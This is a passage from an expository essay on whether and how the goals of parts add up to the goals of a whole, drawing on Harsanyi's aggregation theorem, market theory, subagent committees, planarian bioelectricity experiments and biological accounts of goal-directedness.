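The rule also passes the same-type test, because the sum is itself a utility function and can be added to others at the next level. If each cell has a weight of 1/2 in its organism and each organism has a weight of 1/2 in the pond, each cell has a weight of 1/4 in the pond. The theorem does restrict which goals the pond can have. A pond that aimed at a high stock of food would give both organisms a negative weight and would prefer them both sick. To respect unanimity, the pond would have to aim at the organisms' health, and its stock would be low.

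### Where the weights come from

The theorem does not specify the weights. Let *w* be the weight on cell A and 1 − *w* the weight on cell B.

| The two cells | Payoffs to A and B | Weighted sum | Sum if *w* = 0.5 | Sum if *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only A divides | 5.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 + 3*w* | 4 | 5.2 |
| Only B divides | 2.5 and 5.5 | 5.5 − 3*w* | 4 | 2.8 |
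| Both divide | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If *w* is between 1/6 and 5/6, the sum is highest when both cells hold. If *w* is above 5/6, the sum is highest when only A divides, and if *w* is below 1/6, when only B divides.

The cells' behaviour does not determine *w*, so two observers could agree about everything the cells do and still disagree about the organism's goals. If all of A's payoffs are multiplied by ten, A makes the same choices as before, but the sum with equal weights becomes 55 if both cells hold and 57.5 if A divides alone. An organism that gave the two cells equal weight would then favour A dividing alone, at B's expense.

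In the proof, *w* was the whole's utility for an outcome that gives Ann her best fruit and Bob his worst, so we learn the weights from the whole's preferences. If we already know that the organism cares about V, which treats the cells alike, then *w* must be 1/2. But this uses the organism's goal to find the weights, and the upward test requires us to find the goal from the parts.

Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem involves comparing one person's utility with another's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that John Broome thought the theorem presupposed such comparisons, that Richard Jeffrey thought they followed from it, and that Jacob Nebel, like Harsanyi, rejects both views. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Nebel, since the weights convert each person's scale into the whole's. Mongin (1994) recounts that the economist Amartya Sen wanted more from such a theorem, namely that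 each person's utilities can be specified independently and that the weights stay the same when those utilities change.

Further conditions can determine the weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, require that the whole's preferences stay the same if the parts swap preferences, and they limit which options may affect a comparison. Their rule scores each part's worst outcome 0 and its best 1, then adds the scores with equal weights. For the two cells, this gives 5/3 if both hold, 1 if one divides and 1/3 if both divide, so the organism again aims at health.

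This makes the weights depend on which outcomes the scale includes. In one version of Peitler and Schlag's rule, the scale covers only the available options, and in another it covers everything possible in the setting, whether available or not. Suppose a payoff of 32.5 is possible for cell A, but nothing the two cells can do now would produce it. Under the second version, A's scale covers 30 points instead of 3. Each of A's points then counts a tenth as much as before, and the sum is highest when B divides alone.

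They defend the use of unavailable options with an example about five kindergarten children. Four of them would get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another, and the fifth would die under the first plan and be cured under the second. Counting how many children do better under each plan favours the first. We can see how little the extra toy matters only by comparing it with worse outcomes that neither plan would produce, such as the deaths of the other four. The example is persuasive because we have a fair idea of the best and worst outcomes for a child. It is much less clear which outcomes to compare for a liver cell and a nerve cell.

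### An organism that fits no weighting

Left to themselves, both cells divide. In the table, the sum is 3 for this outcome and 5 for both holding, whatever the value of *w*. So no choice of positive weights describes what the organism does.

This is because both cells would be better off if both held. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that when a whole can randomise among its policies, a policy is Pareto optimal for two parties exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities with non-negative weights. A weighted sum can therefore describe a compromise between the cells, but not an outcome that leaves both worse off than they could have been.

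Negative weights would fit this behaviour, since an organism that gave both cells a weight of −1 would choose to have both divide, which gives them the lowest total utility. Harsanyi's original theorem allows such weights because it requires only that the whole be indifferent whenever all the parts are. But it is hard to believe that an organism's goal is to thwart its own cells when an ordinary conflict between them explains the same behaviour.

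A defender of the theorem can correctly answer that it is conditional, and that this organism doesn't meet the condition of respecting unanimity. So the theorem describes the goal of a whole that has already overcome the conflicts among its parts, but we can't use it to determine whether any particular body or society has done so.

### Cake, coin tosses and fairness

Even when the parts cooperate, a weighted sum may be a poor compromise. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much of it they get, and they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has the greater weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and the smallest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them.

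The indifferent agent is more reasonable than it looks, because it gives cake to whoever's cake takes fewer resources to make. Suppose two recipients share a bag of flour each day. The bag makes two cakes for whichever of them has the easier recipe that day and only one for the other, and each is equally likely to have the easier recipe. If they always split the flour evenly, each can expect 0.75 cakes a day. If all the flour goes to the one with the easier recipe, each can expect 1. Before they know whose recipe will be easier, both prefer the second arrangement, even though one of them gets nothing each day.

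The all-or-nothing result also depends on a tenth cake being worth as much as the first. If each person's utility is instead the square root of the number of cakes they get, splitting ten cakes equally between two people gives a total of about 4.5, while giving them all to one person gives about 3.2. The equal split then maximizes the equally weighted sum.

A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* argues more generally that a sensible procedure may need different weights for different sets of options. Suppose a group always chooses the most equal option. On some days it can give Alice and Bob 4 points each, or give Alice 10 and Bob 1. On other days it can give them 4 each, or give Alice 1 and Bob 10, and in both cases it chooses 4 each. If the weights add up to 1, a weighted sum fits the first choice only if Alice's weight is at most 1/3, and the second only if it is at least 2/3, so no single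 weighted sum fits both.

The same reply applies here as in the flour example. If both kinds of day are equally likely, a group that maximises the unweighted total gives each member 5.5 points on average instead of 4, so both should want it to use the same weights every day. This works only if both members know roughly which options they will face, agree on the weights in advance, and keep the agreement on days when it leaves them worse off. Voting and bargaining procedures are ways to make decisions when members can't meet these conditions.

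Some critics reject the theorem's assumptions about lotteries instead. Suppose Alice and Bob equally need the only dose of a medicine. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that in such a case a society may prefer tossing a coin to giving the dose outright to one of them. The independence condition rules out this preference, because if giving the dose to Alice is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, any lottery between the two is just as good. Scott Garrabrant rejects independence for a related reason. He thinks rational agents should be able to commit to values like fairness based on earlier agreements, or even on agreements they would have made.

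Such commitments matter after the coin has landed. If Alice wins the toss, an agent that prefers tossing to giving will keep wanting to toss again. An agent that treats the first toss as binding can give her the medicine, but its choice then depends on how it reached that point as well as on what can happen next. Independence was meant to rule out that dependence on the past.

A concern for fairness is also a reason to doubt the step in Harsanyi's proof that compares two coin tosses. In the first toss, Ann and Bob do well or badly together, while in the second, one of them always gets the worst fruit. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the tosses, but a whole that dislikes inequality might prefer the first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers therefore accept unanimity for outcomes that are certain and reject it for lotteries.

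One can defend the theorem by describing outcomes in more detail, so that "Alice gets the medicine after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Alice gets the medicine". The whole can then prefer the toss without violating independence. But a utility function can fit any behaviour if outcomes are described in enough detail, so an account that allows this fails the prediction test.

### Parts that disagree about the facts

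Harsanyi's lotteries have known odds. The parts of a real system often disagree about what is likely, and the theorem then breaks down.

Suppose Alice is 90% sure it will rain tomorrow and Bob is 90% sure it won't. They can divide ten cakes equally, or Alice can take all ten if it rains and Bob all ten if it stays dry. Each expects 9 cakes from the bet and 5 from the division, so both want the bet. A whole that adds up their utilities with equal weight values both options equally, whatever it believes about the weather, because Alice and Bob get ten cakes between them either way.

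Unequal weights don't help. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, the bet can give her 5 cakes if it rains and him 10 if it doesn't, and the alternative can give each of them half their prize for certain. Alice then expects 4.5 cakes from the bet and 2.5 from the alternative, while Bob expects 9 from the bet and 5 from the alternative. The whole is again indifferent between the two, whatever probability it gives to rain.

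In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved an early general result of this kind for groups that combine their members' probabilities separately from their utilities. Such a group cannot always respect unanimous preferences unless it takes its probabilities from a single member. Philippe Mongin later showed, as Peitler and Schlag summarise, that a society's preferences cannot both respect unanimity and take the form of expected utility with a single set of beliefs. Zuber (2015) extends the result to many other theories of choice under uncertainty. In his framework, consistent aggregation is possible only if all members and the group itself maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs.

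One way out is to require the whole to respect unanimity only where the parts agree on the relevant probabilities. Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because they disagree about the weather, and they cannot both be right about the odds, so it is not obvious that the whole should defer to their agreement. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler find that under this weaker requirement, the whole's utility is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities and its beliefs are a weighted average of the parts' beliefs.

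Critch keeps full unanimity but gives up fixed weights. He imagines two parties, such as states or a married couple, who know each other's beliefs and jointly acquire a machine to act for them. A Pareto optimal machine must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. Over time, it must also give more priority to the party whose beliefs better predict its observations.

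Suppose the machine in the example starts by giving Alice and Bob equal weights. If it rains, the machine multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, the probabilities that each gave to rain. Alice now has 90% of the total weight and gets the cakes. If it stays dry, Bob gets them. The machine therefore carries out the bet that both wanted. If it keeps raining and their forecasts stay the same, Alice's weight is 9 times Bob's after one day and 729 times Bob's after three.

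The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes's rule for updating beliefs. Critch shows that the machine acts like a single agent that is unsure whether it lives in Alice's world or Bob's, and that cares about Alice's utility in the first and Bob's in the second. It therefore still maximises expected utility and in that sense passes the same-type test. But its priorities depend on its history, so an observer who missed that history could not work out whom it will favour, even with perfect knowledge of both parties' goals and beliefs. The parties also have to bargain over the starting weights, so the earlier problem arises again there.

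### Markets that do not act like one maximiser

A market may have no one who sets weights or decides for the whole. In a simplified version of an example from *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, two traders, Alice and Bob, together own 60 peppers and 20 mushrooms. Alice prefers peppers and ranks her possessions by peppers² × mushrooms. Bob prefers mushrooms and ranks his by peppers × mushrooms². An outsider offers 3 peppers for 1 mushroom.

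| Owner of all the goods | Score before the trade | Score after the trade | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 72,000 | 75,411 | Accept |
| Bob | 24,000 | 22,743 | Refuse |

The market holds the same goods in both rows and receives the same offer, but it responds differently. No utility function over its total stock of peppers and mushrooms can explain this.

In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a far more general result: the rationality of individual traders puts almost no limits on how a market's total demand responds to prices. Consider a rule for how much of each good the market wants to buy or sell at each set of prices. If the rule is continuous, doubling all prices makes no difference, and total purchases match total sales in value, then some group of ordinary maximising traders will behave that way, at least while no price gets too close to zero.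 For instance, total demand for a good can rise when its price does, even if every trader has ordinary preferences.

In 1992 the economist Alan Kirman used such results to criticise the representative agent, an imaginary single consumer whose choices stand in for those of a whole economy. He argued that assuming every individual is a maximiser gives no reason to think the economy behaves like one. Even when a single consumer's choices match the economy's totals, that consumer can be a bad guide to people's interests, because it may prefer the first of two situations when every real person prefers the second.

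A representative agent does exist if, at given prices, everyone would spend an extra unit of income in the same way, because moving wealth around then leaves total demand unchanged. Under textbook conditions, the outcome of a competitive market is also Pareto optimal, so some weighted sum of the traders' utilities describes it. But the weights depend on prices and on who owns what, so the sum changes when either does. A sum can therefore describe a market's outcome, unlike the behaviour of the two cells, but the market still has no stable goal of its own.

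### Committees that might merge

The usual argument for treating a system as a utility maximiser is that it could otherwise be exploited. A market, however, resists exploitation but has no utility function. In *Why Subagents?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed describing such systems as committees of maximisers in which every member has a veto. Four years later he changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* he and Lorell argue that such a committee tends to turn into a single maximiser.

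The example is a committee of two, David and John, who share a pizza and will have several chances to trade it for one with a different topping. They accept a trade only if both prefer it. The last column of the table shows the sum of their utilities, weighted equally.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
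| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both committee members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. The committee therefore won't swap anchovy for either of the other toppings, or either of them for anchovy, so its preferences are incomplete. This lack of preference can't be treated as indifference, because anchovy would then have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, even though the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

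The committee can do better by signing a contract. John promises not to veto a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. If the second kind of offer is more common, David may lose too much anchovy, so they let chance decide whether a promise binds. Suppose they expect 10 offers of the first kind and 40 of the second. John's promise always binds him, and David's binds him in only a quarter of cases. On average, 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and pepperoni replaces mushroom on 10 pizzas, which both men prefer.

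Once both promises hold, the committee ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. A weighted sum gives exactly this order if David's weight lies between 1/3 and 2/3. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon) shows that if preferences may be incomplete, the whole corresponds to a set of weighted sums instead of one. A committee with vetoes uses all the possible weights at once and makes a change only if it is acceptable under every weighting. The contract narrows the range of weights, and whether committees merge depends on whether their members will settle on weights.

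Wentworth and Lorell call their argument a sketch and list several gaps in it. David and John plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. If they disagree about which offers will come, there may be no probabilities that suit them both, although a bet or insurance might help. The bargaining could also break down.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) challenges the conclusion by proving that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid both certain losses and missed certain gains if it plans ahead. At each point it considers all its available plans and follows one that no other plan beats. If David and John knew that an offer of anchovy would lead to an offer of pepperoni, they would accept both and never be left with mushroom. They wouldn't need a contract or a settled preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

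The remaining question is whether such an agent's preferences gradually become complete as it makes choices. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the water was just as acceptable when it set out. If the agent meets options it had never considered, its preferences can become more complete, but only up to a fixed limit. A commenter on the paper objects that the rule completes the preferences all at once, when the agent picks a plan.

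Many parts of nested systems lack the abilities that contracts and forward planning require. Nate Soares, whose counterargument changed Wentworth's mind, wrote up their debate as the dialogue about markets. In it, Wentworth describes a market that receives two offers. One would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and the other would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. The market refuses both because each would hurt one of the traders. Soares replies that competent traders would accept both, after which Alice would give Bob a pepper and each would be one pepper richer. Wentworth concedes much of this but observes that the argument will not lead to side deals between the pancreas and the thalamus in ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Soares agrees that many existing systems miss such gains.

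The two-cell organism is one of them. Both cells would gain from an agreement to hold, but they can't make it binding.

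## Goals built up from cells to organisms

The cells of an injured salamander rebuild a lost leg and stop growing when it is complete, even though cells cannot make explicit agreements. Biologists who try to explain this usually start from how cells connect and signal to one another, rather than from what each cell would gain by acting alone.

### Cells that share signals

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, holds that single cells have small goals, such as keeping their acidity within limits, and that signalling joins these into larger goals. He compares systems by their "cognitive light cone", which is how far away and how far into the future a system can pursue its largest goal. The name comes from physics, where a light cone is the region of space and time that light from an event can reach. A bacterium swimming towards sugar deals with its immediate surroundings over the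 next few moments, so its cone is tiny. The cells of a salamander's leg work together over weeks to restore a structure thousands of times longer than any of them.

Much of what joins cells into a larger system is electrical. Every cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and many cells exchange charged atoms through small channels called gap junctions, so the voltage in one part of a tissue can affect cells far away. In *Michael Levin talk on bioelectricity at Stanford chemical engineering colloquium*, Levin says that the body's tissues "form electrical networks that make decisions" about anatomy. He also argues that a signal arriving through a gap junction doesn't show which cell it came from, so a cell responds to its neighbour's injury much as it would to its own. He explains cancer as the result of a cell losing its connections and falling back on its own small goals.

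### Worms with two heads

Levin's main evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, with Levin as senior author, showed that briefly disturbing the electrical connections between a worm's cells can permanently change the body it regrows (*Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, 2017).

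Durant and colleagues cut the heads and tails off worms of the species *Dugesia japonica* and kept the trunks for three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. Then they moved the trunks to spring water and examined them three weeks after the cut. Some of the regrown worms had a head at each end. Others looked normal, and the researchers at first thought the octanol had failed to work on these. To check, they cut both kinds again.

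| Worms that were cut | Treatment after the cut | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated worms | Octanol | Nearly 600 | 25% two-headed, 72% normal-looking |
| Normal-looking worms from the first row | Water | 155 | 23% two-headed |
| Normal-looking worms from the first row | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% two-headed |
| Two-headed worms | Water | 100 | All two-headed |
| Two-headed worms | SCH-28080 | 102 | 34% one-headed |
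| Normal-looking worms from the first row | SCH-28080 | 100 | 1% two-headed |

Octanol washes out of the tissue within a day, but two-headed worms kept regrowing two heads through months of repeated cutting. The normal-looking worms had changed too, since about a quarter of them grew a second head when cut again in plain water. This is hard to explain by chance. *Planarian regeneration in space* estimates that one laboratory kept about 15,000 untreated worms of this species over five years without seeing a two-headed one.

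Durant and colleagues then looked for what set the normal-looking worms apart. The worms' tails had the same genetic markers as ordinary tails, and their dividing stem cells were in the usual places. In an ordinary worm, cells in the head have a weaker voltage across their membranes than cells in the tail. But in the treated worms that later grew two heads, cells in the tail had a weak voltage too.

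If the voltage pattern controls the outcome, restoring it should restore the normal body. The drug SCH-28080 strengthens the voltage by blocking a pump in the membrane. About a third of the two-headed worms given the drug grew back with one head, and these worms kept regrowing one head through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 worms given only the solvent stayed two-headed.

The voltage dye reached only the outermost few layers of cells, so the pattern deeper in the body is unknown. Durant and colleagues also could not rule out a difference in some gene they had not tested. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* describes planarians of another species that regrew heads of a different shape after similar treatment with octanol. But in *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity*, a study of microscopic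 flatworms, none of the two-headed animals had two-headed offspring.

### What the worm is aiming at

Durant and colleagues define a worm's target morphology as the anatomy that stops growth and remodelling once the worm reaches it. This target passes the prediction test because it rules out some ways a cut worm might regrow. It also cannot be inferred from the worm's genes or present shape, since the treated worms were clones and some looked exactly like untreated worms until the second cut.

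The target of a normal-looking treated worm is harder to identify. Two pieces of the same worm can turn out differently, with odds of about three to one in favour of a single head. Durant and colleagues suggest that in an untreated worm, a body-wide signal constantly suppresses this randomness, and that octanol breaks the signal down. On their model, the normal-looking worms have lost a definite target without acquiring a new one, so only the two-headed worms have clearly exchanged one target for another.

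Okasha thinks that inner representation is the most promising way to make goal-directedness an objective property. A system could contain a state that stands for the goal, compare that state with its present condition and act to reduce the difference. The voltage pattern is a good candidate for such a state, since changing it changes where growth stops. But it could also act as a simple switch, without representing a whole body, for example if a wound with a weak voltage always grew a head. *The role of early bioelectric signals in the regeneration of planarian anterior* fits this simpler reading. Weakening the voltage of the injured tissue during the first three hours after a cut was enough to produce two-headed worms.

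Octanol matters for the upward test because it changes the connections between cells without changing their genes. If the cells' own goals also stayed the same, the worm's target depends on how the cells are organised as well as on what they are. Goals could still be compositional, but we would need a rule for working out from the cells' goals and connections whether the target is one head or two. Levin's cognitive light cone doesn't provide that rule, because it measures the size of a goal, and one-headed and two-headed bodies are about the same size.

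Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019) come closer to a rule in *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*. Their model, also from Levin's laboratory, calculates how morphogens, chemicals that influence what cells build, move through a fragment of worm. It predicts what share of fragments from each part of the body will regrow abnormally, and it did well on cuts that nobody had tried before. But it derives what the worm builds from the movement of chemicals, without giving the cells any goals.

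Levin sets no lowest level for goals. He treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree and looks for it both in networks of genes and proteins inside the cell and in groups of animals. A society would have a large cognitive light cone (the range of space and time its goals cover) if signals between its members let them pursue outcomes that none of them could reach or even notice alone.

### Resolving frustration

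The computer scientist Richard Watson proposes a way to measure how much more of an agent a whole is than its parts. Parts are frustrated when the constraints between them are not all satisfied. Watson measures a system's competence by how well it resolves these frustrations, which may require temporarily increasing frustration to reduce it later. He regards this delayed gratification as the mark of goal-directed behaviour. The competence can belong to the system rather than its designer if the system acquires it through experience, as the relationships between its parts change.

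An invented network of four cells, A, B, C and D, shows how this could work. Each cell is on or off, and a tie between two cells is satisfied when they are in the same state. Strong ties (strength 3) join A to B and C to D, and weak ties (strength 1) join A to C and B to D. A cell's frustration is the total strength of its unsatisfied ties, and the network's frustration is the total strength of all unsatisfied ties. At each step, the cell that can reduce its own frustration the most switches state. The network settles when no cell can reduce its own frustration by switching.

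Suppose A and B are on while C and D are off. Both weak ties are unsatisfied, so the network's frustration is 2. If A switched off, it would satisfy its tie to C but break its stronger tie to B, raising the frustration to 4. A therefore stays on, and B stays on for the same reason. If A did switch off, B would then switch off too and the frustration would fall to 0, but the network stays stuck at 2 because the first switch would increase its frustration.

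There are 16 starting arrangements, and the network reaches zero frustration from 14 of them. It gets stuck only if it starts with A and B in one state and C and D in the other. The ties can also change with experience. Each time the network settles, the tie between any two cells in the same state gains 0.1, and the tie between any two cells in opposite states loses 0.1. This includes the ties from A to D and from B to C, which start at 0. Researchers call this Hebbian learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb.

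Suppose the network runs once from each of the 16 arrangements, the changes to the ties then take effect, and the network repeats this round twice more. After the three rounds, A's tie to B is 7.8, and its ties to C and D are 4.6 and 3.6, which total 8.2. If the network starts in the arrangement where it used to get stuck, A now switches off, B follows, and every tie is satisfied. Measured by the original ties, the frustration still rises from 2 to 4 before it falls to 0. No one rewarded the network for getting there, and each tie changed only in response to the two cells it joins, so there is no need to explain where a reward for the whole comes from, which is a difficulty for reward-based accounts.

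One reason to treat lower total frustration as the network's goal is that the cells' own steps already reduce it. Two cells share each tie, so whenever a cell reduces its own frustration, the network's total falls by the same amount. Learning makes the cells better at reducing that total.

The same reasoning fails for the two-cell organism. A cell there gains 0.5 by dividing, whatever the other cell does. Half the number of dividing cells therefore rises by 0.5 with every self-interested step, but it is highest when the organism's health is zero, and the cells' total payoff falls with each step. The four cells in the network have a coordination problem, since the same arrangement leaves them all better off and none would gain by leaving it, whereas the two cells have opposed interests. To score how well the organism resolves their conflict, an observer would have to decide how much each cell's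 loss counts, which is again the problem of choosing weights.

Watson's measure applies to any system whose parts constrain one another, so it has no lowest level. It applies even to the atoms in a magnet, for which physicists also use the word "frustration", although a magnet that never learns would score poorly. Watson applies the idea to cells, organisms "and perhaps other biological scales". A society would qualify if its members' relationships changed in ways that helped it escape bad arrangements.

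### Direction from above

Levin and Watson both explain goals from the parts up, whereas Babcock and McShea argue in *Agency as Internal Control* that direction comes from above. Babcock and McShea accept Nagel's two marks of a goal, persistence and plasticity, and ask what kind of structure could produce them. Their field theory holds that a goal-directed entity moves inside a larger structure, a field, which can guide it wherever it is.

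One of their examples is a dung beetle taking its ball away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it. The beetle uses the pattern of polarised light in the sky to keep its course over stones and through grass. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. A beetle needs eyes, nerves and muscles to use the light, but these alone cannot supply the direction. A fixed sequence of steps stored in its brain would fail at the first stone that knocked it off course.

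Babcock and McShea describe a growing embryo in the same way. Morphogenetic fields, which are chemical gradients that extend over many cells, guide its cells as they move, change type and switch genes on and off. If a cell goes astray, signals from the field nudge it back. Genes help make the chemicals and the machinery that responds to them, but the genes inside one cell hold no information about what the body needs where that cell sits.

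Babcock and McShea argue that an organism directs itself when both the field and the thing the field guides lie inside the organism. A swimmer carried out to sea by a current is goal-directed in their sense but is not acting as an agent. A swimmer who leaves the shore to get away from noisy children is acting as an agent, because the wish for quiet is a large-scale state of the swimmer's own brain that guides the smaller centres controlling the muscles.

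The planarian experiments fit this view as well as they fit Levin's. A voltage pattern across the body affects what the cells at a wound build. But the cells also produce the voltages, and both octanol and SCH-28080 act on channels or pumps in the cells' membranes. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a field directs the cells or is only something they jointly maintain.

Guidance from above also differs from handing down a goal. Babcock and McShea stress that the sky has no intentions, so the beetle's aim of getting away from the pile is not part of a larger aim. Under the same-type test, the field and the beetle are different kinds of thing. The field alone does not determine the goal either, since another insect could use the same light to fly home. Babcock and McShea acknowledge that their theory does not predict whether an entity will be goal-directed when it enters a field,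 because that depends on the entity's internal mechanisms.

Field theory also sets no lower limit on what can have a goal. It counts a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, with gravity as its field, so Nagel's marble would count too. The theory also covers whole lineages. On the Aldabra atoll in the Indian Ocean, birds of the rail family have evolved flightlessness more than once, and Babcock and McShea treat the island's ecology as the field that directed them. Such a lineage has a goal but no agency, because its field lies outside it. By the same standard, a society would be an agent to the extent that whatever guides its members is part of the society.

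### Staying in existence

Defenders of the organisational account think a falling rock has no goal because it loses nothing if it misses the bottom of the well. But an organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it will fall apart, so some outcomes are good or bad for it whether or not anyone is observing it.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain a part's function by how it and the other parts depend on each other. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and veins need the pumping to maintain themselves, and the heart needs them in turn. Their needs also determine how fast the heart should pump, so a heart can do its job badly. The account excludes the marble in a bowl, because the marble does nothing to maintain the bowl. It also answers Bedau's complaint that a definition of goals without a notion of value cannot distinguish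 a goal from a resting point.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) define goal-directedness as maintenance biased towards viability, meaning towards the conditions that let a system keep producing itself. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all hold a steady state, but a thermostat's standard comes from the person who set it. López-Díaz and Gershenson reserve "agency" for systems that also anticipate, by adjusting how they interact with their surroundings based on what may happen next.

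An organism's particular goals are harder to derive from survival. Barandiaran and Rama begin with habits, which maintain themselves much as a river deepens the bed that channels it. Many habits form a web that an animal has to keep coherent. They treat a goal as a temporary state of this web that constrains which movements the animal makes. Behaviour counts as goal-directed only if the animal starts it in relation to a goal, adjusts it when something interferes, and registers success, persists or gives up as appropriate.

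Barandiaran and Rama apply this to a mistake that babies make. A baby who has found a toy several times under cloth A will often reach for A again after watching someone hide the toy under cloth B. They interpret this as a breakdown of coordination between the baby's goals and its established patterns of movement. These goals form a nested network, but they all belong to one baby. They resemble the marathon runner's goals, and we learn little from them about how a baby's goals relate to those of its cells.

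When applied across levels, the organisational account starts from the whole. In the two-cell organism, holding keeps the organism healthy, so holding is a cell's function and dividing is a malfunction. But a living cell also maintains itself, so by the same reasoning it has its own standard, and the account doesn't determine which standard takes priority when the two conflict. The organism's basic goal would be to continue existing, whatever its cells' goals were. Two observers could therefore agree on that goal, as the upward test requires, but they would not have derived it from the cells' goals.

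Continued existence is also a poor guide to some behaviour. Pacific salmon swim upstream, spawn and die. A defender could say that the salmon's form of organisation persists in its offspring, but the goal would then belong to the lineage rather than the individual fish.

Unlike field theory, this account has a lowest level at which goals exist. An enzyme does not rebuild itself, so it has a function in the cell but no goal of its own. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe a range of chemical systems between simple reaction networks and fully self-constructing ones, so the boundary is gradual. A society might have a goal of its own if it produced the conditions it needs to continue, as a state does when it trains officials who collect the taxes that pay for training more officials. The two-cell organisms' pond does not produce such conditions, so it has no goal of its own.

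### Unity of purpose

Okasha asks when it makes sense to treat an evolved organism as an agent. Biologists often explain behaviour as if an animal were pursuing its own fitness, roughly its success in leaving offspring. They might say that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because she wants the queen's offspring raised instead. The bee has no such wish and, in Okasha's view, just follows her hormones. The explanation is a metaphor for why the behaviour evolved.

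The metaphor works only if the organism has what Okasha calls unity of purpose, which means that its various traits evolved because they all contribute to one overall goal. He gives three cases in which unity partly breaks down:

- Some male fruit flies of the species *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome whose genes prevent them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. The fly ends up with far fewer sperm, but the X chromosome benefits.
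- An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs a sheep to complete its life cycle.
- In a hypothetical case, a gene in female mice makes a mother kill any pup that lacks a copy of the gene. The gene could spread even though the mother loses offspring.

A biologist can explain each of these traits by asking what benefits from it, but anyone who treats the fly, the ant or the mouse as a single agent pursuing its own fitness will misunderstand what it does. Okasha says such cases are exceptions because organisms have evolved ways to suppress internal conflict, including dividing chromosomes fairly among sperm and eggs. Most organisms are therefore unified enough for the metaphor of a single agent to capture a real pattern.

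Unity of purpose gives a limited upward rule. If all of an organism's genes benefit from the same outcome, that outcome is the organism's goal, and no one has to choose how to weight the genes' interests. When those interests diverge, the rule doesn't determine a goal. It also fails the same-type test, because on Okasha's view only the whole organism has a goal, while its traits have functions.

Okasha's requirement of unity may be too strict. According to a project description from the John Templeton Foundation, real organisms contain much internal diversity and some conflict, for instance from mutations and gut microbes, and this diversity is an evolved feature that organisms need to work properly. A mammal, for example, depends on gut bacteria whose reproductive interests differ from its own. Okasha can reply that he requires only approximate unity, but he gives no measure of how much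 conflict is too much.

The lowest level in this account is the gene, whose "interest" is just whatever causes more copies of it to exist. The account doesn't require genes to be unified themselves. It could extend to societies whose members have nearly the same reproductive interests, such as some ant colonies. Human societies rarely meet that condition, and the two organisms in the pond don't meet it either, because each eats food that the other could have had.

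### Critics of goal talk

Many biologists distrust talk of goals when the subject is a cell or a tissue. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that hardly anyone denies that living things seem to pursue goals, but that there is disagreement about what this means. One view is that genetic instructions alone produce this appearance. The article suggests that some of the resistance may come from discomfort with the idea that life is more than a genetic program, but it also warns that talk of agency could derail the study of mechanisms.

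Bourrat and Barron distinguish whether something is a candidate for goal-directedness from whether explaining it in terms of goals is useful. Explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and need less computation than a step-by-step account, and they can suggest hypotheses. They can also leave out critical details and lead researchers to wrong conclusions.

The idea that a worm stores a pattern for future repairs gave Durant and colleagues a reason to cut the normal-looking worms again, when most laboratories would have counted them as failures of the treatment. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* show the danger of such explanations. They take long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to study the route before they set off. Okasha describes experiments showing that the spider does not plan, but chooses its direction at each moment by a simple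 rule about whether horizontal lines are in view. A researcher satisfied that the spider had planned its route would have missed this rule.

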